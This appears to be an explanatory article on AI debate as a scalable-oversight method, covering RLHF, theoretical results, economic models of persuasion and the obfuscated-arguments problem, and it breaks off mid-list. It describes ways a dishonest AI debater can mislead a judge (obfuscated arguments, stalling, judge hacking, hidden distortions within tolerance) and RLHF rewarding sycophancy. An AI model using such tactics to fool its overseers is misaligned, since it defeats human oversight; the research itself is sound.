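# AI Debate Before a Human Judge, and How Persuasion Can Block Deliberation

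## What is AI debate, and what does it have to do with deliberation?

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model standing in for one, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that each debater would expose the other's errors, so that the judge could rule correctly on questions well beyond her own knowledge. Experiments have given mixed results, according to the survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

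AI debate also bears on how people reason with one another. When we try to learn from someone who has something to gain, it can be hard to tell a good argument from a clever trick. A judge listening to two skilled debaters faces the same difficulty under controlled conditions. AI systems that became very good at persuasion would make this harder. It is less clear whether AI systems arguing opposite sides could make it easier.

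### Why human ratings are not enough

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it is not very useful as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model from Meta that was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several further stages of training, the best known of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

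RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, the language model produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

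RLHF relies on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is, as Lambert puts it, far easier than producing a good one. It is now only one part of the training that follows text prediction. Developers can reward correct results directly when a program can check them, as it can for many mathematics problems, so human preference matters most where no such check exists.

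A rater's choice records which response looked better than the alternative, and that response may not be correct. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists misleading information and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) among the behaviours that unreliable feedback can reward. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that every method in this family, including debate, ultimately relies on a human whose judgement can fail.

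Irving and his co-authors arrived at debate by asking what happens as tasks get harder. If a person can do a task herself, a machine can learn it by copying her. There are other tasks she can't do but can still recognise when done well. For example, she may not know how to make an oddly built robot do a backflip, but she knows a backflip when she sees one. On still harder tasks, she can't judge the result even with an explanation, because any flaw is too subtle for her to find. One could train a system to point out flaws, but some of the flaws it reports may not be real, so somebody has to point out what is wrong with the criticism, and then what is wrong with that reply. Continuing this process leads to two systems of roughly equal strength, each free to attack whatever the other has just claimed.

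### A debate from question to reward

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss.

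The 2018 paper gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice, an AI debater, proposes Alaska. The judge cannot easily assess this answer on its own, without knowing whether somewhere better exists. Bob, the other debater, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that, and now Alaska looks right again. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

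The judge should not end the debate just because she feels certain. She would have felt sure after Bob's opening, and then sure of the opposite after the passport objection, but each time she lacked a fact that the next speaker supplied. The exchange also leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, such as beaches, summer temperatures and the time of year. It follows a single line of dispute, on the assumption that two strong opponents will each steer towards the other's weakest point. For the same reason, debaters may not change their answers midway. If Alice had replied to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bob's answer had already beaten her first one.

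The judge's verdict becomes the reward for training. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, the technique behind the strongest programs for Go and chess, in which copies of a model repeatedly play against each other and training reinforces the winning behavior. Humans would not have to judge every round, because developers could train another model to predict the human verdict, much as they do in RLHF. The finished system would not need to hold a debate for every question either. It could give just its opening answer, having learned in training that a bad opening answer loses.

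All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, honest answers win, and training pushes towards honesty. There are theoretical reasons to expect this from perfect players, but the paper treats it as an empirical question for real debaters and judges.

In the original game, both debaters may pick the same answer, so neither has to lie. Its designers hoped that well-trained debaters would both tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Experimenters usually assign one debater the true side and the other the false side, because they want to know whether the judge can tell them apart. For example, Carro and her co-authors had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.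 Both wrote at the same time in each round, because earlier work had found that a debater who speaks second can gain an unfair advantage. The experimenters did not train the debaters on the verdicts, so an experiment like this tests the judging half of the proposal but not the training half.

Judges can also give a probability for each answer, as they did for Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters as a proxy for future AI systems in most of their work. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave their answer. If the judge finished at 80% for one answer and 20% for the other, the debaters scored about −0.32 and −2.32. The judge's score was the logarithm of her probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round she requested. On average, she did best by reporting what she believed and stopping when another round no longer seemed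 worth the deduction.

### Consultancy, and a different thing with the same name

Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed, to find out what the opponent contributes. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant to defend either the right answer or the wrong one. The judge knows both candidate answers and can question the consultant. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate.

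Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a non-expert deals with a single expert she has no independent reason to trust. Consultancy is deliberately worse because it forces the expert to mislead half the time, whereas an ordinary trained model may be right much more often. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore measures how well each stands up to a dishonest expert, more than how often ordinary models mislead people.

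If the judge consulted only Bob on the holiday question, she would hear about Bali's warmth. She could ask about drawbacks, but she would have to know which ones to ask about, and Bob would have no reason to bring up her passport.

But an opponent is useful only if the judge responds to the better argument. People have prior beliefs and biases, and a debater trained against a judge may learn to exploit them, which Carro and colleagues, among others, call judge hacking. The blog post that accompanied the original proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury but conceded that humans might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe. A few months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and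 deception.

Much of the recent literature uses "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a procedure that takes the majority answer after a set number of rounds, with no judge and no reward for beating another model. The aim is to get better answers from a group of models, not to supervise them.

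In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested multi-agent debate on seven language benchmarks and found that voting alone produced most of the improvement that others had credited to the discussion. They also proved that, in a simplified model of the process, the agents' beliefs form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its present value. In that model, another round of discussion does not, on average, make an agent more likely to be right. This is a serious objection to multi-agent debate, but it does not apply to debate before a judge, because the judge may learn new things from the debaters and the debaters have a reason to look for each other's mistakes.

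### Where persuasion comes in

Three years after co-writing the debate paper, Christiano described a problem that a judge's verdict does not settle. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021) divides much of human activity in two. Deliberation is thinking and talking in order to work out what is true, what one wants or how to settle a disagreement. Competition is the struggle for resources and influence, such as making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. Christiano feared that AI would speed up competition until competition determined what people came to value, and the views that spread best crowded out the views people would have reached on reflection.

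He suggested separating deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are now people rather than debaters. Each could have an AI system compete on their behalf, earning money and providing protection, and take as long as necessary to think. If the AI systems did their job well, Alice and Bob's conclusions would not depend much on the competition between the systems.

As Christiano observed, persuasion complicates this division because it belongs on both sides. Alice can hardly deliberate well without talking to Bob. He knows things she doesn't, he may have the best arguments for a view she has never taken seriously, and if their wishes conflict, they will have to talk to reconcile them. But the same conversation lets Bob influence her for his own ends, by filtering what he tells her or playing on her fears. Christiano did not think that building AI systems that faithfully try to do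 what their users want would solve this problem, and he was unsure whether any clean solution existed. An AI advocate, meaning a system that argues for a particular person or group with a stake in the outcome, might be perfectly loyal to Bob and so help him manipulate Alice.

Authors use the vocabulary of persuasion in different ways. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses "persuasion" as the broad term, which is the most convenient choice. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. It is rational when it works openly, through reasons and evidence that the other person can examine. It is manipulation when it works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, and deception is manipulation that produces false beliefs.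 Arguing in good faith means aiming at a sound conclusion together with the other side and being willing to accept correction.

These definitions do not sort every case. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and their example is the selective use of facts. The holiday debate contains a case of it. Alice's point about the passport may have been perfectly true. If she also knew about the two-week service and kept quiet, was that manipulation? She said nothing false, and the judge could have checked every word, yet the judge came away with the wrong idea. In a debate this does limited harm as long as Bob is there to supply the missing fact. In a private conversation it could go uncorrected for good. (With AI systems there is the added puzzle of whether a model can intend to mislead anyone. Jones and Bergen largely step around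 it by asking whether misleading output depends on rewards or instructions, which is something one can test.)

Another difficulty is that the rules of debate don't require good faith. A debater that changed its mind halfway through and said so would lose. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this is unnatural compared with human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They propose a competition in the hope that watching it will help a judge in some of the ways deliberation would. The judge has no stake in who wins, whereas Alice and Bob are arguing their own dispute, and each must weigh arguments from someone who has a stake in it.

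One question is whether debate favors the truth when the debaters know far more than the judge and care only about winning. The other is whether people who distrust each other can still learn from argument when either of them might have the help of a very persuasive AI. A good answer to one question may not help much with the other.

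## Why might a contest between two debaters reward the truth?

Because debate is a zero-sum game, neither debater has any reason to let the other's mistakes pass. Irving and colleagues also conjectured that lies are harder to defend than to refute. For these two reasons, they hoped that both debaters would be honest in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy.

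A lie may be hard to defend because it needs further lies to support it. Irving and colleagues built a website where people can play a small game that illustrates this. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both his first one and the rest of the picture, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Often she won't need to, because if Bob doesn't disprove a claim about a pixel by revealing it himself, he has in effect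 admitted the claim. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they played it only informally.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from a related premise, that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments, and looks for rules for choosing a winner that use this advantage. Neither the conjecture nor the premise has been proved, but theorists can work out which questions a judge could answer correctly if the debaters played perfectly.

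### From checking an answer to refereeing a game

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

On its own, the program can solve only problems in the class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If an AI system gives it an answer with supporting evidence, the program can handle every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time program can check a proof of "yes". For example, finding a wedding seating plan that keeps every pair of enemies apart may take enormous effort, but anyone can check a finished plan table by table. In logical notation, the judge decides whether ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some evidence x makes the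 program H accept the question q.

Many questions have no evidence of this kind. If Alice claims that Alaska is the best place for a holiday, she is claiming that no better place exists, and no single fact about Alaska proves that. An opponent helps because he can look for a better place. The question becomes whether some answer x survives every objection y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

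A small game shows how having an opponent helps the judge. Alice and Bob take turns, Alice first, making four choices in total, each between two options. The game has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible endings, and the judge can easily tell who has won in each one. To work out by herself which player would win if both played perfectly, she might have to check many of the endings and reason backwards. If the players are good enough, she only has to check the ending they reach.

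Suppose Alice has a winning strategy. She makes the right first choice, Bob replies in one of two ways, she has a right answer to each reply, and Bob makes the last choice, again between two options. Bob's choices can therefore lead to four endings, and Alice wins all of them. Even if the other 12 endings were all wins for Bob, he would still lose, because Alice's choices keep the game from reaching them. If Alice has no winning strategy, then Bob has one, because he can answer each of her choices with a reply from which she cannot force a win. Exactly one player can therefore force a win, and if both play perfectly, the judge can tell which one from the ending. With 100 choices instead of four, there would be about 10³⁰ endings, and the judge would still look at only one.

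Debate can help a judge find the truth only if the rules give the winning strategy to whoever defends the true answer. Irving and colleagues show how that can work with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test without having counted any primes herself. If Alice had given the correct total and correct counts at every split, Bob would have had no error to identify, so the honest debater wins whatever the other one does.

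Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has some judging program for which perfect play gives the right answer, but a human judge is not a program chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Bob also has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and with limited computing power he may be unable to tell. This makes obfuscated arguments possible, in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

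### How firm is the incentive to be honest?

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of powerful players convincing a limited judge to 1981 work on theoretical computing machines. Their own design makes honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. An earlier design for the same class of problems guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy had a winning reply, which might depend on that strategy in complicated ways. It also worked only on average over many questions, not on each one. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are also much easier to reach by training.

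One example is a dispute about published research. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the papers in a field, two thirds by her count, are correct and support it. If most of them don't, the true share is at most half, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she counted in her favor. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a false claim, and a few repeats will probably catch her. If checking a paper takes another breakdown of the same kind, the chances multiply, so after four levels a single attempt has at least a 1 in 256 chance of success. Repeated attempts would still take far less work than checking everything.

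If Alice had claimed 50 papers out of 99, one mistake would have been enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have had to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and if he can show this, she loses. But the rule also stops an honest debater from using a true argument that depends on a bare majority, so they have to find a sturdier one.

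These results describe debaters who already play well, and there is little theory about whether training would produce such debaters. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), earlier models of learning in debate assumed that the equilibrium answer was the correct one. In the paper's own model, an answer counts as a mistake if it differs from the true answer, and nobody knows in advance how the verifier will rule.

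Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In the protocol they analyzed, a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses if the judge catches a report that is too far off. Small distortions within the tolerance don't affect who wins, but they can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and this adds up over many rounds. Holland, Zhu and Xue suggest checking for distortions that persist from round to round, which limits the problem but gives the judge more work. The theorems about honesty concern only the verdict, so a judge could reach the right one and still pick up a slanted view of something else.

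### The digit experiment of 2018

The original paper's one formal experiment used images because language models were then too weak to hold a debate. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of each digit. It classified 59.4% of digits correctly from six pixels chosen at random from the inked part of the image, and 48.2% from four.

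Irving and colleagues then let two debaters, who could see the whole image, choose the pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, or four in another version. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The debaters played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and an image counted as a success only if the honest debater won all nine. The honest debater did so on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

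Much of this depended on a rule that both debaters commit to a digit at the start. In a looser version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its claim as the debaters revealed pixels. The honest debater's success rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Going second also helped. With four pixels and a commitment, the honest debater won 83.8% of debates when it moved first and 86.7% when it moved second.

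So well-chosen evidence helped a weak judge much more than random evidence did, even though a liar chose half of it. But the setting was easy for the honest debater, because neither debater could fake a pixel. The experimenters also used a search program instead of trained debaters. It had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, which is about as close to perfect play as an experiment gets. The lies that worked followed a pattern, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

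### How much of the debate does the judge have to read?

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to look at. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure of this for yes-or-no functions, called debate query complexity. It is the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript combined, that a judge must inspect in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict.

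A technique called cross-examination keeps this number low. It treats a computation as a circuit of simple steps, called gates, each of which combines two earlier values. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then looks up Alice's value for that gate and the two values that feed into it. In a circuit with s gates, the pointer takes log₂ s bits, so the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 queries, or 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates.

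The same technique works on the judge's own procedure, since Alice can carry it out step by step while Bob looks for an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that debates with O(log n) queries, where n is the number of bits in the input, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. Here O(log n) means at most some constant multiple of log n, and "/poly" means that the judge may also use a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input size. They also proved that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries, and that letting her choose queries at random saves almost no queries.

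Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million and the lower limit for an input of that size. The upper bound is some multiple of it that depends on the problem. Each query reads a single bit, whereas a person judging one step of an argument in ordinary language has to understand the step and might get it wrong. The query count also leaves out the length of the debate, which may be enormous, and the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether debates between real language models need so few checks.

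### What economists found about interested parties

Economists were studying a similar problem decades before anyone proposed AI debate. A decision-maker has to rely on people who know more than she does and want to influence her, and economists asked when competition between those people would bring out the facts.

Whether a debate rewards the truth depends heavily on whether the judge can check what the debaters tell her. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assumed that the decision-maker can check, so the parties can withhold facts but not fake them. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. If a seller refuses to show a test result, she can assume it was bad, which gives every seller with a decent result a reason to show it. Someone less sophisticated, or who doesn't know what tests exist,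 won't draw that conclusion. Competition alone generally won't make up for this, but it can if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), all the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, some party wants them known. In a debate between a true answer and a false one, the debater with the true answer is such a party, provided that this debater also has evidence the judge can check.

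The outlook is much worse if the judge can't check anything. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) likens competitive debate to what economists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and impossible to verify. Each debater presents whatever suits its side, so the judge learns nothing from the transcript and might as well ignore it. The paper proves that, in this model, her expected error is the same after the debate as before. Cheap talk can be informative in other settings. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a 2002 result by the economist Marco Battaglini, who showed that two senders can reveal everything when the uncertainty has several dimensions. Still, debate looks far more promising where the judge can test at least the last step of the argument.

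Gentzkow and Kamenica also asked when competition is guaranteed not to reduce the information people get. They describe two drug companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug will work for them or reveal nothing.

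If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious patients now buy. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because patients who always buy choose the rival's drug when they learn that the other won't work for them. Both companies therefore stay silent, and patients learn less than if the two had colluded.

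Neither company can reveal anything about the other's drug. If they could, each would expose its rival, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call an environment "Blackwell-connected" if each sender, whatever the others do, can bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative. They proved that competition never produces less information than collusion, regardless of what the senders want, if and only if this condition holds. A debate meets it only if Bob can expose the flaws in Alice's case without her help, which he can't do if she alone has seen a crucial document. Their model also assumes that all the senders act at once, whereas debaters usually take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that when senders move in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of prompting revelations that it would regret.

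*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to conversations with several AI models, none of which fully shares the user's aims. In its example, a doctor consults models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each model's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, is higher when the patient does well and when the doctor picks its sponsor's drug. When the doctor picks one sponsor's drug, that sponsor gains what the others lose. If every relevant company takes part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' utilities equals the doctor's own utility.

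More generally, the condition is that there are non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ, adding up to one, and a constant c such that, for every action a and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where Uᵢ is the utility of model i, u is the user's utility and ε is the permitted error. In geometric terms, the user's utility lies close to the convex hull of the models' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages, give or take a constant. Collina and colleagues proved that, in every Nash equilibrium, the user then does at least as well as she would with one perfectly aligned model, minus at most 2ε.

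The proof is short. Suppose one model switched to behaving as a perfectly aligned model would. The user would do at least as well as with an aligned model, because she could ignore all the others. In an equilibrium no model gains by switching, so no weighted average of their utilities goes up either. But one of those averages is nearly the user's own utility, off by at most ε before the switch and ε after it. The switch therefore can't improve her position by more than 2ε, which means that she was already doing almost that well. (The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever model makes it. That is true when an aligned model could teach the user which action is best for her.)

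The models in this theorem are closer to advocates than to debaters, because their objectives depend on what the user does, not on who is named the winner. The user must know how each model behaves and draw the right conclusions from everything it tells her, which is a demanding requirement. The models' biases must also be able to cancel out in a weighted average, which can't happen if they all lean in the same direction. Collina and colleagues found, using opinion survey data, that a weighted average of many language models' answers could match a person's views more closely than any single model did. This supports the condition on bias but doesn't show that real companies' products would compete as the theorem requires. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the case of a single misaligned model, where there is no competing model to protect the user.

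### Where competition fails

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, looked for questions on which honesty loses even though every argument is true. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. Each debater gets N arguments. The judge then forms an estimate, and the debater whose answer is closer to it does better. If the correct answer depends on no more than N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on one more, the winning answer can be as far from the truth as the scale allows.

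Suppose the question is whether all 20 parts of a machine work. They do, but the judge starts out thinking that each part has an even chance of working. Each debater has ten turns. The honest one demonstrates ten working parts, while the dishonest one, who claims the machine is broken, talks only about the color of the casing. The judge has learned nothing about the other ten parts, so she puts the chance that they all work at 1 in 1,024, and the dishonest debater wins.

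This result depends on two assumptions that designers of a debate might be able to avoid. First, the debaters in the model cannot make general claims. In the original proposal, Alice could say that every part works and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't, and a single test would settle the matter. Kovařík and Carey agree that such claims seem critical to the success of debate. Second, their judge takes the evidence at face value, forgetting that the debaters chose it. The sceptical judge Milgrom and Roberts had in mind would ask why Bob never pointed to a broken part in ten turns.

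On other questions the judge's opinion never settles. For example, the answer might depend on whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even. A judge who has seen all but one of the switches may still have no idea which it is. If she believes that most switches are off, she will feel sure of her answer after every argument, then reverse it whenever a debater reveals another switch that is on, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This matters in practice, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second debater when language models take turns.

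A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious and takes a long time to explain away. In the holiday debate, Bob needed one turn to answer the passport objection. If he had needed five and the judge had only had patience for three, Alaska would have won.

An honest debater does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then shifts the judge's belief by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, both sides use their strongest points, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge may still end up wrong if one side has much more unused evidence when time runs out.

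Kovařík and Carey's judge at least hears both sides, whereas people outside a formal debate choose whom to listen to. *Can Media Pluralism Be Harmful to News Quality?* (Innocenti, 2021) showed that competition can then leave them less well informed than a monopoly would. In its model, two news sources want people to take opposite actions, whatever the facts are. The audience has two groups with different initial beliefs, and each person has time for only one source. Everyone in the audience wants only to take the correct action.

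A source that tries to persuade doubters reveals just enough to change their minds, so the doubters expect to gain nothing from listening. They may as well follow the source that already agrees with them. But a source whose audience already believes it has no reason to say anything that might raise doubts, so it provides no information. If everyone within a group follows the same source, the only equilibrium is the one in which each group follows the source that agrees with it and learns nothing.

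Innocenti applies the model to vaccination against COVID-19. People who doubt that a vaccine is safe can see that a pro-government outlet is trying to change their minds, so they turn to an anti-vaccine outlet and learn nothing there. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition doesn't help here, because their model assumes that everyone takes in every message. Innocenti found that a platform could make competition useful again by directing people's attention. Debate does something similar by putting both sides in front of one judge, but this helps only if she attends to both.

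### What each result assumes

| Result | Assumptions about the debaters or sources | Assumptions about the judge or audience |
|---|---|---|
| Debate can settle any problem in PSPACE (Irving and colleagues) | Perfect play and unlimited computing power | Never errs on the final statement, and uses a judging rule that fits the problem |
| Honesty won most digit games (Irving and colleagues) | Thorough search, pixels that nobody can fake, and answers fixed at the start | A fixed image classifier |
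| The judge needs O(log n) queries (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Unlimited computing power, and a full record of every step | Can look up any step and check it correctly |
| Honesty is a dominant strategy (Li and colleagues) | Can divide the claim so that a few errors don't overturn it | Judges the last subclaim correctly, and accepts in advance how subclaims combine |
| Opposed parties bring out the facts (Milgrom and Roberts) | Strongly opposed interests, and evidence that they can withhold but not fake | Can verify the evidence |
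| Competition never informs less than collusion (Gentzkow and Kamenica) | Each can supply alone whatever all could supply together, at no cost, and all act at once | Takes in every message and updates correctly |
| Competing models do nearly as well as an aligned one (Collina and colleagues) | Fixed behavior, and biases that nearly cancel in some weighted average | Knows how each model behaves and draws correct conclusions |
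| Truth wins when facts are revealed one at a time (Kovařík and Carey) | Only true statements, and enough turns to cover every relevant fact | Updates correctly on each fact |
| Rival sources leave people uninformed (Innocenti) | Opposite aims that don't depend on the facts | Different initial beliefs, and time for only one source |

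## What if a false argument is too long to check?

In the dispute over the number of primes below a million, Bob won because he knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from locating the error. In this obfuscated arguments problem, the dishonest debater gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step.

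Barnes and Christiano tested the 2018 proposal with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems about, for example, an iceberg or a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, a requirement meant to ensure that the problems would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block them.

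One trick was to use a vague term early and define it later, once it was clear which claim was under attack. The researchers countered this with cross-examination. With AI debaters, Bob can question a saved copy of Alice from the moment she used the term. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Alice must either risk contradicting herself or settle every detail of her argument in advance, which lets Bob concentrate on the flaw.

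Cross-examination doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because Bob can't find the flaw even when every detail is specified. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she and her copies can answer every question consistently.

Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks another statement, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Someone who is unsure about A can't tell which. Alice then defends each assertion in the same way, using new statements she is unsure about, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

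As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### One false step in a hundred

An argument might have 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. If one step is false, neither debater knows which, and the judge has time to check only one, she will find the error 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time she will see a true step, as she would if the whole argument were sound. If she starts with a 50% belief that the argument is sound, checking one true step should raise this only to about 50.3%. Even after checking 50 true steps, she should be only 67% confident.

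The debaters can't help the judge much. If the argument is unsound, an honest Bob can say only that there is a mistake somewhere and that each step has a small chance of containing it, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. In the physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step before the honest side could win, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

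Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that mathematicians can show is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors. They didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain that factors are so hard to find that his failure to produce one is little evidence that the number is prime.

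Giving the judge a reason like this is harder in physics, where honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. An expert may know the answer because she has seen many similar problems, but she still has to give the judge a step-by-step argument, which may be nothing like how she reached her view.

A long argument is much safer if its conclusion can survive several false steps. If the conclusion could be wrong only if at least 20 of the 100 steps were false, ten random checks would find a false step about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search or able to survive several errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

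### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided this difficulty by requiring Alice to use only steps that Bob can check. Their protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the task, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

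The simplest version works as follows:

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question. Some of its steps call for human judgement.
2. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
3. Bob goes through the same steps, predicting what a human would say wherever the procedure calls for judgement. If he finds a mistake, he points to it.
4. The judge checks only that step.

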